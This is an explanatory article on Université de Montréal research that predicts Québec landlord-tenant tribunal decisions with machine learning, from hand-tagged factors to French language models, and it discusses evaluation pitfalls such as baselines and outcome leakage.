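# Karim Benyekhlef and colleagues on predicting Québec landlord-tenant decisions with machine learning

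## The housing tribunal, its decisions and the aim of access to justice

From 2017, researchers at the Cyberjustice Laboratory of the Université de Montréal studied whether a computer could predict the decisions of Québec's housing tribunal, which settles disputes between landlords and tenants. The law professor Karim Benyekhlef directs the laboratory. They hoped that people without lawyers could find out how strong their case was before going to a hearing, or instead of going to one. In *Using Factors to Predict and Analyze Landlord-Tenant Decisions* (2019), Hannes Westermann, Vern Walker, Kevin Ashley and Benyekhlef predicted outcomes from facts that people had picked out of the decisions by hand. Their predictions were no better, or only slightly better, than simple guessing rules. Later models that used the text of hundreds of thousands of decisions scored higher, though part of that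 text could reveal the outcome. JusticeBot, which the laboratory opened to the public in July 2021, shows people past decisions and does not make predictions.

### The tribunal

The Tribunal administratif du logement (TAL) decides disputes over residential leases in Québec. It was called the Régie du logement until September 2020, and the early papers use that name. The tribunal has exclusive jurisdiction over lease disputes worth less than $85,000 (all sums here are in Canadian dollars) and over some matters, such as setting a rent or a landlord's taking back a dwelling, whatever the sum. Landlords bring most of the cases, usually to recover unpaid rent and end the lease. Tenants ask for damages, repairs, or a rent reduction, which lowers the rent owed for a period when the dwelling was defective.

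The Tribunal administratif du logement is by far the busiest administrative tribunal in the province. In the year to March 2022, people filed 63,981 claims, and the tribunal held 66,891 hearings and gave 38,311 decisions, according to its *Rapport annuel de gestion 2021-2022*. *JusticeBot* (Westermann and Benyekhlef, 2023) also reports 930,000 phone calls. Staff answered only 225,936 calls that year, so the larger figure presumably includes the tribunal's automated line. The pressure on the tribunal has since grown. In the *Rapport annuel de gestion 2023-2024* (2024), its president, Patrick Simard, wrote of a volume of claims unmatched in almost thirty years in the field.

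Waiting times depend on the type of claim. In 2021-2022, the average wait for a first hearing was 3.9 months across all cases and 1.6 months for unpaid rent. The average was 15.2 months for the category that includes rent reductions, but one large batch of linked claims had raised it, and the median was 3.7 months. These figures don't include any further wait for a decision. Westermann's doctoral thesis, *Using Artificial Intelligence to Increase Access to Justice* (2023), cites a 2019 study of mould cases in which nine in ten claimants had moved out before the final ruling. Tenants can still win money after moving out, but it is too late for them to benefit from repairs.

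The tribunal also offers conciliation, in which a neutral employee helps the two sides reach a settlement. It held 1,307 conciliation sessions in 2021-2022 and closed 747 files after them, a small number compared with 64,000 new claims.

### The researchers and the decisions

According to a notice in the Cyberjustice Laboratory's *In the medias* pages, Benyekhlef founded the laboratory with Fabien Gélinas, and nearly a decade later the two turned to artificial intelligence through a research project called Autonomy through Cyberjustice Technologies. One of the project's long-term goals was a system tenants could use to estimate their chances against a landlord.

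The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *JusticeBot* page lists Westermann, then a doctoral student in law, as lead researcher. Walker, of Hofstra University, works on the logic of legal rules, which covers how a statute's conditions fit together and which findings a judge needs to reach a conclusion. Ashley, of the University of Pittsburgh, has spent much of his career on programs that reason with past cases. Olivier Salaün, a doctoral student in computational linguistics, worked on the later studies of decision texts. Westermann's thesis gives the fullest account of the 2019 work. Benyekhlef supervised the thesis and Ashley was its external examiner, so two of the four jury members had co-written the study described in one of its chapters.

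This kind of work requires many machine-readable decisions. The public can look up some of the tribunal's decisions through a legal search engine, but the tribunal gave the laboratory the whole collection. The 2019 paper reports 1 million decisions. Westermann later counted 899,522 distinct decisions from 2001 to 2020, supplied as Word files. A typical file begins with the parties' names and the claimant's request, followed by each side's version of the facts, the judge's analysis and a list of orders.

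Such a collection is large, but it shows only the outcomes of landlord-tenant disputes that reached a ruling. It leaves out people who never filed a claim and people who settled first.

Housing also suited the laboratory because it produces frequent disputes over fairly precise questions. Benyekhlef and a colleague, Nicolas Vermeys, had been writing about such disputes since at least January 2014 and proposed calling them "high-volume, low-intensity". Westermann argues that where judges have answered the same question thousands of times, they have probably cleared up most of the ambiguities in the rule, and a newcomer's situation has probably come up before. Cases with little at stake are also less likely to depend on fine points of interpretation or policy, which software handles badly.

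### The problem of access to justice

The authors begin their case for helping people without lawyers with two Canadian surveys of everyday legal problems. For the first, published in 2009, Ab Currie surveyed 6,665 adults by telephone, and 44.6% of them had had at least one such problem in the previous three years. About one in six did nothing about it even though they thought it mattered. Nearly half of those people believed nothing could be done, were unsure of their rights or did not know how to begin. Another 44% dealt with the problem on their own, and two thirds of this group thought public information would have helped them.

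The second survey, from 2021, had similar results. A third of the people with a problem contacted a legal professional and 8% contacted a court or tribunal. Only 21% of all the problems that had arisen in the previous three years had been resolved.

Some of the problems were recent and must still have been under way, so some of the 79% that were unresolved may have been resolved later. Neither survey is about housing in particular. The most common problems in 2021 were trouble in the neighbourhood, harassment and poor medical treatment. The surveys do support the narrower claim that many people take no legal step because they don't know what the law offers them.

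Westermann and Benyekhlef, drawing on the legal scholar Noel Semple, describe three burdens on people who do go to court: expense, time and strain. Canadian lawyers charged on average between $204 and $386 an hour in 2015, so their fees soon exceed the value of a small claim. A case can also take months of waiting and hundreds of hours of preparation. People who cannot afford a lawyer often represent themselves, which adds to the time and strain because they have to work out which forms to fill in and which facts to prove. In a 2013 survey of Canadians who had represented themselves, over 90% mentioned money as a reason, and 80% of the feelings they reported about the experience were negative.

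People without lawyers may also lose more often. Westermann cites Mitchell Levy's study of American federal courts, in which claimants won about half the time when both sides had lawyers and 4% of the time when only the defendant had one. Westermann acknowledges that part of this gap must come from lawyers turning down weak cases.

The American figures should not be applied to the TAL, because the legislature designed its procedure for people without lawyers. Its judges must help both sides impartially and may overlook procedural errors, and the law bars lawyers when a claim is only for a small debt. These rules reduce both the expense of a case and the disadvantage of having no lawyer. The remaining difficulty is largely that people do not know whether the law covers a leaking roof or a noisy neighbour, what a judge will expect them to prove, or how much their claim is worth.

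### Why past outcomes might help

The Civil Code of Québec answers these questions only in part. A landlord may end the lease of a tenant who is "frequently late" with the rent, if the lateness causes serious injury, but the Code does not give a number of late payments. Lawyers call such undefined expressions open-textured terms, and one has to read judges' decisions to learn what they mean in practice. Judges also consider factors that are not in the Code. Westermann and Benyekhlef found that in bedbug cases judges consider whether the landlord acted quickly and whether the tenant cooperated with the treatment.

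Past outcomes also matter for bargaining, because they help each party estimate its "best alternative to a negotiated agreement" (BATNA), meaning what it can expect if the talks fail. For a tenant and a landlord, that alternative is usually a hearing. Suppose a tenant claims $1,000 after months of bedbugs, and in ten similar cases judges awarded about $1,000 six times and nothing four times. The claim is then worth roughly $600, ignoring the time and trouble of a hearing. Settling for $600 leaves neither side worse off on average and spares both the hearing. If the tenant feels certain of winning and the landlord thinks the claim is hopeless, they are unlikely to agree on that figure. The estimate is reliable only if the ten cases really are similar, which is hard to judge.

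The Tribunal administratif du logement publishes summaries of its decisions on its website and recommends using them to prepare a claim or a conciliation session, for instance to estimate damages. It warns that each case is different and depends on the evidence.

Benyekhlef has argued publicly for the work in broader terms, warning in an undated Fonds de recherche du Québec profile, *For a more accessible and innovative justice system*, that people's frustration with slow, costly and complicated procedures would end in a "loss of confidence in the judicial system". On 13 May 2020, Québec's economy ministry granted him $201,000 to introduce JusticeBot at the tribunal and at the legal aid office of Montréal and Laval. According to Chaire LexUM's announcement, *New research funding to put artificial intelligence at the service of judicial* (2020), giving people legal information and a list of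 decisions in comparable situations would encourage them to settle and so reduce the tribunal's backlog. This was a hypothesis in 2020, and the grant funded a pilot project to evaluate the tool's effects.

### How to judge a prediction

A few ideas from machine learning are needed to read the results. They are easiest to see in a toy example.

A factor is a recurring fact, such as bedbugs or mould, that tends to strengthen or weaken one side's claim. The idea goes back to HYPO, a program by Ashley that used factors to generate arguments about trade secrets. The label is the outcome the model has to predict, here whether the judge granted a rent reduction. Suppose researchers have read fifty cases and noted the factors and label of each. They give the program forty cases as training data, and it looks for a pattern linking factors to labels. They hold back the other ten as test data, because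 a program could score perfectly on cases it has already seen by memorising them.

Suppose the program learns a crude rule that predicts a reduction whenever there are bedbugs or mould. Its results on the ten invented test cases are as follows.

| Case | Factors | Judge's decision | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | bedbugs, mould | reduction | reduction |
| 2 | bedbugs | reduction | reduction |
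| 3 | mould, no heating | reduction | reduction |
| 4 | noise | reduction | none |
| 5 | bedbugs, noise | none | reduction |
| 6 | mould | none | reduction |
| 7 | noise | none | none |
| 8 | poor insulation | none | none |
| 9 | noise | none | none |
| 10 | poor insulation | none | none |

Accuracy is the share of predictions that are right. Here the model got seven of ten right, or 70%. Whether that is good depends on the baseline, the score of a trivial rule. Judges refused a reduction in six of the ten cases, so a program that always predicted "none" would score 60%. The model got only one more case right than that, which could easily be luck with so few cases.

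Precision measures how far one can trust a prediction of a particular outcome. The model predicted five reductions and three were right, so its precision for reductions is 3/5, or 0.60. Recall is the share of actual reductions that the model found, which is three out of four, or 0.75. The F1 score is high only when both precision and recall are high. It is calculated as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which is 0.67 here.

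Cases 4, 7 and 9 have the same single factor, noise, but the tenant won case 4 and lost the other two. No rule based only on these factors can predict all three outcomes correctly. Perhaps the noise in case 4 was worse, or the tenant had better evidence, but the list of factors doesn't include those details.

If the tenant instead wins case 1 and loses the other nine, a program that always answers "none" is 90% accurate. It uses no information about bedbugs or mould, and it misses the only winning claim, so its recall for reductions is zero, and by convention so is its F1 score. A second program that predicts reductions in cases 1 and 2 makes one mistake and is also 90% accurate, but its F1 score for reductions is 0.67. Only the second program would help a tenant decide whether to file, and accuracy alone doesn't show this difference.

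## Predicting rent reductions from 44 hand-tagged facts

The study behind *Using Factors to Predict and Analyze Landlord-Tenant Decisions* began in the autumn of 2018. The team planned a program that would question tenants about their dwelling and estimate how a judge would see it. In the mock-up screens, a chat window asks whether the apartment is in a bad state, offers a list of problems and then asks for details, such as how long the bedbugs have been there. The tenant then sees similar decisions, a curve of the sums judges awarded in them, and the remedies that might be available. In the paper, the team called this work the JusticeBot Project, but Westermann later renamed it FactorBot to avoid confusion with the public tool. The team never finished the interface, but they built a prediction model, a set of tagged decisions and part of a map of the legal rules.

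### Where the rules run out

Walker and a colleague, Ivan Galindo da Fonseca, wrote out the rules for ending a lease as a tree, with the conclusion at the top and the conditions for it underneath. Under article 1863 of the Civil Code, a tenant can have the lease ended if three conditions hold together:

- the landlord has failed to perform an obligation;
- the tenant or another occupant has suffered a "serious injury";
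- the landlord's failure caused that injury.

Each condition can have further conditions beneath it. Article 1910, for example, obliges a landlord to deliver a dwelling "in good habitable condition" and to keep it that way. Breaching either duty counts as failing to perform an obligation, so the tree joins the two duties with "or", but joins the three conditions above with "and".

A computer can work through such a tree backwards. It starts from what the tenant wants, here the end of the lease, and requests only the facts that bear on the conditions for it. This works until the program reaches an open-textured term such as "good habitable condition". Adding branches to the tree won't settle whether a dwelling with mould in one bathroom meets that standard. The team planned to train a separate prediction model for each such term, including "serious injury", on how judges had applied it. They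 tried the idea only on "good habitable condition".

### Reading and tagging the decisions

The collection held 38,286 decisions from 2017, the most recent year the team had. Of these, 594 cited article 1910 or one of two related articles, 1854 and 1864, which cover peaceable enjoyment and repairs. The team drew 202 of them at random. Some proved irrelevant, and the annotators tagged others more than once as a check, which left 149 cases for analysis. The sample is not purely random because the team added extra bedbug cases to study them more closely, so the share of cases that involved bedbugs, 27.5%, does not measure how common bedbugs are in the tribunal's work.

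Between ten and twenty law students volunteered to read the decisions in weekly sessions. In some areas of law, researchers can copy the more or less fixed list of considerations that judges go through. There is no such list for the condition of a dwelling, so the team used grounded theory, a method in which researchers start without a theory of what they will find, note recurring themes as they read, and keep refining them. The team looked for objective facts, which tenants could recognise in their own homes without knowing any law. When a fact seemed likely to recur, they gave it a hashtag, such as #mold or #rats, and they ended up with 44 factors.

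The list of tags kept growing as the students worked, so a decision read early on could lack a tag the team added later, even though it contained the relevant fact.

The students tagged a fact only if the judge accepted it as proved or the other side did not contest it, since only those facts should influence the decision. This is sensible for studying judges, but the planned tool would apply a model trained on these facts to claims that no judge had assessed. A tenant who alleges mould at a hearing and fails to prove it gets no #mold tag, while a tenant using the program would enter the mould before any hearing.

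Bedbugs were the most frequent factor (41 cases), followed by the landlord's failure to do repairs (27), mould (16) and leaking rain (16). Some cases had no factors. Westermann gives the total number of tags as 202, but the most frequent factors in the thesis's table add up to 242, which implies an average of at least 1.6 tags per case.

A tag can cover very different situations, since a few spots of mould and an apartment full of it both count as #mold. For 39 of the bedbug cases, the team therefore recorded how bad the infestation was, how many weeks it lasted, who caused it, how helpful the landlord was, and whether the tenant cooperated with the exterminators.

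To check the tagging, more than one annotator read 14 of the cases. They chose exactly the same factors in 6 of them, or 43%. This is a strict test, because a difference over one of the 44 factors counts as a disagreement about the whole case. Two readers who differed at random on 2% of the yes-or-no entries would produce identical lists only about 41% of the time. But 2% of 44 is nearly one disputed factor per case, which is a lot when a typical case has only one or two factors. The annotators agreed about as often, in 45% of cases, on the single question of how long a bedbug infestation lasted. Bedbugs sometimes disappeared after treatment and came back, the parties disputed the dates, and the judge did not always say which version was right.

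### What went with a rent reduction

To compare awards between cheap and expensive apartments, the team measured rent reductions in months of rent. If a judge takes 10% off the rent for four months, the reduction is 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 months' rent. When a case had more factors, judges were more likely to grant a reduction, and the reductions tended to be larger.

Both findings are plausible, since a dwelling with mould, no heating and a leaking roof is worse than one with only a leaking roof. But the tagging rule probably explains part of the pattern. A tenant who proved nothing has no tagged factors and little chance of a reduction, so cases with no factors should mostly be losses, whatever the dwelling was like.

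The table gives more detail on the bedbug cases. A judge can award "moral damages", which are money for distress and inconvenience, separately from a rent reduction.

| Finding in the decision | Cases | Rent reduced | Average reduction | Average moral damages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who caused the infestation** | | | | |
| Landlord | 1 | 0 | $0 | $2,000 |
| Tenant | 2 | 2 | $460 | $0 |
| Not discussed | 36 | 25 | $481 | $270 |
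| **Severity** | | | | |
| High | 9 | 9 | $889 | $300 |
| Medium | 23 | 14 | $379 | $392 |
| Low | 7 | 4 | $216 | $0 |
| **Landlord's help** | | | | |
| Helpful | 23 | 17 | $489 | $183 |
| Not helpful | 7 | 4 | $429 | $830 |
| Not discussed | 9 | 6 | $442 | $189 |
| **Tenant's cooperation** | | | | |
| Helpful | 11 | 9 | $790 | $437 |
| Not helpful | 11 | 9 | $275 | $109 |
| Not discussed | 17 | 9 | $383 | $335 |

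Severity shows the clearest pattern. All nine tenants with a severe infestation got a reduction, compared with 18 of the other 30. Nine cases picked at random from these 39 would all be wins only about 2% of the time. The pattern is fairly strong for such a small sample, but the table makes so many comparisons that one or two striking results could turn up by chance. The "medium" group is also mixed, because the students used that label whenever a decision did not specify the severity.

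The rows on fault cover too few cases to be useful. Tenants won both cases in which they had caused the infestation themselves and lost the one case in which the landlord had caused it. The figures for unhelpful landlords are also unreliable. On average, judges awarded more moral damages against them than against helpful landlords, as one would expect, but reduced the rent slightly less often. The group has only seven cases, so a single award of $2,000 adds about $286 to the average.

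The rows are consistent with one another only if the averages count losing cases as zero. Tenants with a medium infestation received $379 on average, but those who won a reduction received about $620. A tenant deciding whether to file would want the $379 average, unless they were already confident of winning, in which case the $620 average would be more useful.

### Training the model

The team labelled a case as a win for the tenant if the judge reduced the rent and a loss if not. This was a substitute for the ideal label, whether the judge found the dwelling to be in good habitable condition, because decisions often leave that unclear. The substitute has some basis in the Code, since a tenant can ask for a reduction whenever the landlord fails to perform an obligation, without having to show serious injury.

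The substitute can be wrong in both directions, as two later cases in the Tribunal administratif du logement's *Summaries of decisions* show. In *Mabrouki c. Assad* (2018), the judge found a dwelling with rats and mice unfit for habitation, ended the lease and awarded the tenants $1,190. The study's method would have counted the case as a loss because the tenants had not asked for a rent reduction. In *Lefoulon c. Blagojevic* (2019), the judge reduced the rent by 30% because of construction work in the building next door, which the method would have counted as a dwelling in bad condition. The number of the 149 cases with this problem is unknown, but the bedbug table contains at least one doubtful label. It lists the tenant whose landlord had caused the infestation as a loss, although that tenant received $2,000 in moral damages.

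The model took 44 yes-or-no answers for each case, one per factor, and predicted whether the judge reduced the rent. It was a random forest, a collection of decision trees. A decision tree is a flow chart that the computer builds from the training cases. It might first split the cases by whether there was mould, then split the mould cases by whether the landlord had failed to do repairs, and so on until it reaches a prediction. A single tree easily picks up patterns that appear in its training cases only by chance. A random forest builds each tree from a random selection of cases and factors, then combines the trees' predictions, which cancels out some of the errors caused by these patterns.

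The team used eight-fold cross-validation because, with so few cases, setting aside one fixed group for testing would have wasted data. They divided the cases into eight groups of 18 or 19, trained the model on seven and tested it on the eighth, and repeated this until they had tested it on each group once.

Westermann calls the results "rather sobering". The model's precision was 66.5%, compared with 57.7% for always predicting a reduction. The baseline figure is the share of cases in which the judge reduced the rent, 86 out of 149. If Westermann uses "precision" in the usual sense, about two thirds of the reductions the model predicted were real. But the thesis doesn't report recall or accuracy, so one can't tell how many reductions the model missed or how many of the 149 cases it got right.

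The model's advantage over the baseline disappeared when the team kept only cases with at least one factor. It had probably learned little beyond the rule that tenants with no proved defects lose. That rule would be almost useless in practice, because people who open a program about problems with their apartment will nearly always report at least one, and they cannot know in advance that a judge will accept none of them.

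The finer bedbug factors did not help much either. Always predicting a reduction would be right in 27 of the 39 bedbug cases (69%), and the trained model was not much better.

### Why the predictions were weak

Westermann considers the loss of information the most important reason. A judge hears witnesses and looks at photographs, but puts only a small part of this into the written decision. The students then reduced the decision to a few tags. The team also had to leave out the landlord's counterarguments, because tenants cannot know them before the hearing.

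Tagging can leave out details that matter to the outcome, as two of the tribunal's summaries show. In *Binette c. Freundlich* (2021), a tenant had lived with bedbugs and cockroaches for more than a year. The judge granted a 25% rent reduction, worth $1,033, and $2,000 in moral damages. In *Chabot-Fournier c. Gagné* (2019), tenants left because of bedbugs and claimed $6,262, but the judge found that the landlord had dealt with the problem diligently and ordered the tenants to pay three months' rent. The tag #bedbugs fits both cases and does not record whether the landlord was diligent.

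The special bedbug factors did cover the landlord's conduct, and prediction was still poor. This is at most weak evidence against Westermann's explanation, because the team also cut the number of cases from 149 to 39 when it added the detail. Having so few examples could have cancelled out any benefit from the detail.

The small number of cases is a convincing reason by itself. Forty-four yes-or-no answers can combine in more than 17 trillion ways, and many factors appeared in fewer than ten cases. Cases were scarce because tagging them took a lot of work, at least for the general model. The team had not sampled 392 of the 594 relevant decisions from 2017, and they had many earlier years to choose from. More cases would presumably have helped with the rarer factors, but it is hard to guess how much because the thesis doesn't compare models trained on smaller and larger parts of the data.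 Such a comparison would have shown whether performance was still rising at 149 cases.

Inconsistent tagging must also have made the predictions somewhat worse. If two careful readers tag the same decision with different factors, the model partly learns the readers' habits. Some factors also required legal judgement, although the tagging was meant to be objective. For instance, tagging a landlord's failure to do repairs requires knowing which repairs the landlord was obliged to do.

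The list of factors was also incomplete. In *Why Do Tenants Sue Their Landlords?* (2022), Salaün, Gotti, Benyekhlef and colleagues called the manual method costly and noted that it covered only a tiny portion of the decisions. To find tenants' problems automatically, they used topic modelling, in which a program groups passages with related vocabulary or meaning and lists each group's typical words. They applied it to the factual sections of 1,381 tenant claims and asked two people without legal training which groups described a real problem for a tenant. The groups that both people accepted matched 22 of the 44 factors and added 12 new themes, including plumbing faults without a leak, poor air quality, internet access, lighting, and access for disabled people.

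These additions suggest that the 44 factors left out things tenants complain about. Salaün and colleagues did not test whether a longer list would predict outcomes better. By the same standard, the automatic method also missed half of the original factors, so it could supplement the students' reading but not replace it.

Language models later offered another way to reduce the work. In *Using LLMs to Discover Legal Factors*, Gray, Savelka, Ashley and colleagues (2024) had such models propose factors and definitions from court opinions, with a little human help. The resulting factors predicted outcomes moderately well, though not as well as factors defined by experts. This suggests that drawing up a list of factors was less of an obstacle by 2024 than it had been in 2019. The method still misses facts that the written decision leaves out.

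Westermann also compares the study with earlier systems that predicted outcomes accurately from hand-coded cases. Most of those systems dealt with areas of law where judges consider a limited set of factors. That may well explain the difference in accuracy, but some of the systems also had hundreds of cases to learn from, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the type of law from the effect of the amount of data.

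Westermann's broadest claim is that prediction might fail even with every factor recorded, because judges can use common sense and discretion in situations that have never come up. This doubt contributed to the later decision to have JusticeBot show past cases and leave the assessment to the user. The 2019 experiment is poor evidence for such a general claim. It tested one kind of model on one legal term, with 149 cases and unreliable tags, so we would expect it to fail whether or not judges are predictable.

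### Statistics without predictions

The authors still thought the approach could be useful to lay people and lawyers. Tenants would only have to describe facts, and the program would connect these to the law. The tagged cases could also provide statistics, even if the model could not predict who would win. Westermann gives the example of a tenant who learns that tenants who win similar cases are awarded $200 to $400. The tenant might decide that a hearing isn't worth the trouble, or use the range to negotiate a settlement.

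This use avoids the weakest step of the design, but it depends on the same tags and the same small groups. It also requires deciding which cases count as similar. If a tenant has only mould, it is unclear whether the figures should include apartments that also had a water leak, since it is hard to tell how much of the award was for the leak.

The amounts also depend on what tenants ask for. Westermann points out that if most people claim only $200 for a problem, judges are unlikely to give them more, and the statistics will make $200 look like the value of the claim. In *Laroche c. SHDM* (2018), another case summarised by the Tribunal administratif du logement, a tenant with cockroaches asked for a 30% rent reduction and $2,500 in moral damages, and the judge granted both in full. It is unknown whether a larger claim would have succeeded, so a program would need to show the amount claimed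 next to the amount awarded.

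## Predicting outcomes from the text of hundreds of thousands of decisions

Hand-tagging gave the team 149 usable cases out of a collection of nearly a million decisions. Software can instead extract the outcomes by searching each decision for phrases that show what the judge ordered. A model then learns to predict those orders from the rest of the text. This gives researchers plenty of cases, but the model relies on text that a judge wrote after hearing the evidence.

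### ProceZeus

Developers working for the laboratory had already tried this on a smaller scale. Cyberjustice Lab's *ProceZeus*, whose documentation dates from 2018, was a chatbot that asked tenants and landlords questions, predicted what a judge would order and listed the five most similar past decisions. The developers collected facts and outcomes with search patterns that matched a phrase and its variants. One pattern might detect that the rent was more than three weeks late, and another that the judge ended the lease.

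The documentation lists accuracies from 79.8% to 100% for 14 outcomes on 40,003 decisions. Accuracy was 99.95% on whether the judge declared a dwelling uninhabitable. The percentages fit a test set of 8,001 decisions, which would mean four mistakes on this outcome. But if judges made that declaration in only four of those cases, a program that always answered "no" would have the same accuracy. The software could print how often each outcome occurred, along with precision, recall and F1, but the documentation doesn't include these figures.

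Accuracy in predicting whether the judge ended the lease was 93.5%, and here the score probably reflects a real pattern. Salaün, Langlais and Benyekhlef (2021), in *Exploiting Domain-Specific Knowledge for Judgment Prediction is no Panacea*, found that judges ended the lease in 46.1% of the decisions in a much larger collection. If the ProceZeus sample was similar, always answering "no" would be right only about 54% of the time. But the pattern is an easy one, because the Civil Code allows a landlord to end the lease when the rent is more than three weeks late, and whether it was that late is one of the facts the program took from the decisions. In the documentation's sample request, three of the 14 outcomes are also listed among the facts. If the trained model received them too, it was given part of the answer.

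### The whole collection in 2020

In 2020, Salaün, Langlais, Lou, Westermann and Benyekhlef studied the whole collection. They started with 981,112 decisions by 72 judges, from 2001 to early 2018. After they removed duplicates and decisions with missing information, 667,305 remained.

Landlords brought 89% of these cases and tenants 11%. Landlords coincidentally also won 89% of their claims, while judges rejected 69% of tenants' claims wholly or partly. The gap between the two sides is probably smaller than these percentages imply, because partial wins are counted differently. A landlord who recovered part of the rent counts as a winner, while a tenant who asked for $3,000 and received $2,500 counts among the 69%.

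The team reduced every verdict to three labels:

- penalty, when the judge orders the defendant to do something such as pay damages or leave the dwelling;
- agreement, when the judge enforces a settlement between the two sides;
- rejection, when the judge refuses all or part of the claim.

Judges at the tribunal write the key verbs of their orders in capitals, so a program could label decisions by searching for words such as CONDAMNE (orders to pay) and REJETTE (rejects). A decision can have more than one label. Automatic labelling made it practical to cover hundreds of thousands of cases, but it lost a lot of detail. For example, a decision gets the label "penalty" whether the tenant wins $100 or $10,000.

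The team trained separate models for landlord claims and tenant claims because their outcomes differ so much. They compared three inputs. The first was only metadata, such as the place of the hearing, the judge, the type of each party and who attended. The second added the first line of the decision, as a rough substitute for the facts. The third added all the text before the verdict.

With metadata alone, the models hardly improved on the baseline for tenant claims, but beat it on almost every measure for landlord claims. That improvement might not help someone preparing a case, because nobody knows before the hearing whether the other side will turn up. With the first line, every model beat the baseline, and a simple method based on short strings of characters did slightly better than more elaborate ones.

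The best results came from the full text and FlauBERT, a neural network already trained on large amounts of general French text. The team trained it further on the tribunal's decisions, and it got all three labels right in 85.2% of landlord claims and 74.6% of tenant claims.

### Two warnings about the scores

The authors warned that some scores can be inflated when one outcome is much more common than the others. A rule that predicts "rejection" for every tenant claim has a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score for that label is 2 × 0.69 × 1 ÷ 1.69, or about 0.82. Always predicting "penalty" for landlord claims gives 0.94 by the same calculation. All the models in the study scored above 81% and 94% on these two labels, but these two rules reach roughly those levels without using the text of the decisions.

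The same effect raises any average that gives common labels more weight. On one such average, FlauBERT scored 93.7% for landlord claims and 84.9% for tenant claims. The authors recommended two stricter measures: accuracy, which here requires every label to be right, and the macro-averaged F1 score, which counts each label equally. FlauBERT's accuracy of 74.6% on tenant claims shows that it learned something about them, because a rule that always predicts rejection and no other label would be right in at most 69% of them. The equivalent limit for landlord claims is 89%, which is too high for a useful comparison.

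Their second warning was that the text before the verdict can reveal the outcome because it includes the judge's legal analysis, which the team could not efficiently separate from the facts. FlauBERT may have improved with the longer text because it had more facts or because it picked up the judge's conclusions. Its input was limited to 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), so it probably missed the end of longer decisions, where most of the analysis is, but many decisions are short enough to fit.

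Suppose the judge in an old case wrote that the tenant did not meet the burden of proof. A model trained on such decisions can learn that this phrase goes with a rejection, and will then correctly predict the outcomes of other old cases that contain it. But a tenant who hasn't filed a claim yet has no such sentence to enter, because no judge has heard the case. The model's score on old decisions therefore doesn't show how well it would do on new claims.

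Removing the legal analysis would only partly solve this, because judges also choose which facts to mention. A judge who is about to dismiss a claim has reason to dwell on gaps in the evidence.

COHUBICOL's *Exploring the Use of Text Classification in the Legal Domain*, a review of a 2017 system that classified court rulings, similarly objects that a real forecast would start from the parties' briefs, evidence and arguments, which are very different from a judgment. The review adds that the word "prediction" may lead lawyers and policymakers to think the field is more advanced than it is.

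### Adding the Civil Code

In their 2021 study, Salaün and colleagues replaced the three labels with 23, which distinguish, for example, an eviction from an order to pay. To try to keep the judge's reasoning out of the input, they removed every paragraph that cited an article of law and limited the remaining text to 128 tokens. They then tested whether legal knowledge would improve the predictions of CamemBERT, another French language model.

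The added knowledge was the Civil Code articles that the judge had cited. The team supplied it in three ways. The first was a list of 445 yes-or-no entries, one per article. The second used numbers to represent each article's place in the Code, so that articles in the same subsection had similar numbers. The third was the wording of the articles, which went through a second copy of CamemBERT. The team excluded decisions with no cited article or no label, leaving 544,857.

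The table gives F1 scores for some of the labels, in percent. The last two rows cover all 23.

| Outcome | Share of test cases | Text only | With list of articles | With place in Code | With wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant must pay money | 92.7 | 98.3 | 98.4 | 98.5 | 98.6 |
| Eviction | 57.7 | 94.0 | 96.7 | 96.5 | 97.1 |
| Claimant's request denied | 37.0 | 77.6 | 78.0 | 78.5 | 77.9 |
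| Tenant must pay the rent | 1.7 | 69.0 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 91.3 |
| Claimant must pay money | 1.1 | 72.5 | 83.6 | 78.3 | 86.0 |
| Defendant must take some action | 0.4 | 57.3 | 51.1 | 56.0 | 51.9 |
| Claimant must take some action | under 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Macro-averaged F1 | | 59.4 | 62.6 | 63.2 | 61.1 |
| Cases with every label right | | 63.9 | 67.0 | 66.4 | 66.7 |

The articles raised the share of fully correct predictions from 63.9% to at most 67.0%. They made little difference to the most common outcomes, where scores were already high, but a large difference to a few rare ones associated with particular articles. The clearest example is an order to pay the rent. Judges who make this order often cite article 1973, which in some cases lets them choose between ending the lease and ordering the tenant to pay.

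This improvement would not be available in a real forecast, because a tenant preparing a claim doesn't know which articles the judge will cite. The team had deleted the paragraphs that cited articles because these might hint at the verdict, but adding the list of cited articles restored some of those hints. The "text only" column is therefore closer to what a forecasting tool could achieve, although that text still came from finished decisions.

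The model was weakest on rare outcomes. An order for the landlord to make repairs presumably falls under "defendant must take some action", where the score was 57.3% without the articles and lower with them. The study also combined landlord and tenant claims. In 80.3% of the cases where the defendant had to pay, the defendant was a tenant, so the overall scores mainly reflect landlords' claims and are weak evidence of how well the model would work for a tenant with a complaint.

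The researchers called the models "legal parrots" that did well only on the most stereotyped disputes, such as the eviction of a tenant who has not paid, and judged them unusable for giving legal help across a wide variety of cases. They also searched CamemBERT's internal weights for an explanation of its predictions but found nothing they could interpret, so a tenant would have received a predicted verdict without any reasons.

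The score also depends on which outcomes researchers keep and how they weight them. If the team had weighted each label by its frequency, the average F1 would have been 91.6%. A well-known Chinese dataset of criminal cases leaves out charges and laws that appeared fewer than 30 times. Salaün and colleagues kept nearly all labels, and planned to compare this "realistic" setting with a "laboratory" setting that excludes the rare ones.

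### Finding problems in the text

Salaün and colleagues wanted to keep legal language out of their 2022 topic model of tenants' problems, so they needed decisions with a clearly separate section for the facts. They started from 12,102 such decisions, fewer than 2% of the number in the 2020 study. A prediction study limited to such decisions would have lost most of its data, and therefore its main advantage over hand-tagging.

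The team compared a method that groups passages by shared vocabulary with one that groups them by meaning. The study's two lay readers agreed that 33% of the topics from the second method described a tenant's problem, compared with 10.5% from the first. The better topics were sometimes more specific than the students' factors, distinguishing between noise caused by jackhammers, loud music, running children and poor soundproofing. The readers did not always agree on what counts as a housing problem. One accepted only physical defects and rejected topics about harassment or violence, although tenants do go to the tribunal over these.

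Westermann, Benyekhlef and colleagues also built a tool called CASE (Computer Assisted Semantic Exploration) for writing search rules by hand. A rule for finding infestations might be "bedbugs OR exterminator". The tool uses statistics on which words occur together to help the user choose terms, and the user then tests and revises the rule. On four datasets, these rules were shorter and easier to understand than machine-learning models, but the best models classified texts more accurately. Such rules could tag facts in far more decisions than students can read, and anyone could check why a decision received a tag.

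Later work moved further from prediction. In *Conditional Abstractive Summarization of Court Decisions*, Salaün et al. used language models to summarise decisions for JusticeBot users.

### Forecasts with newer language models

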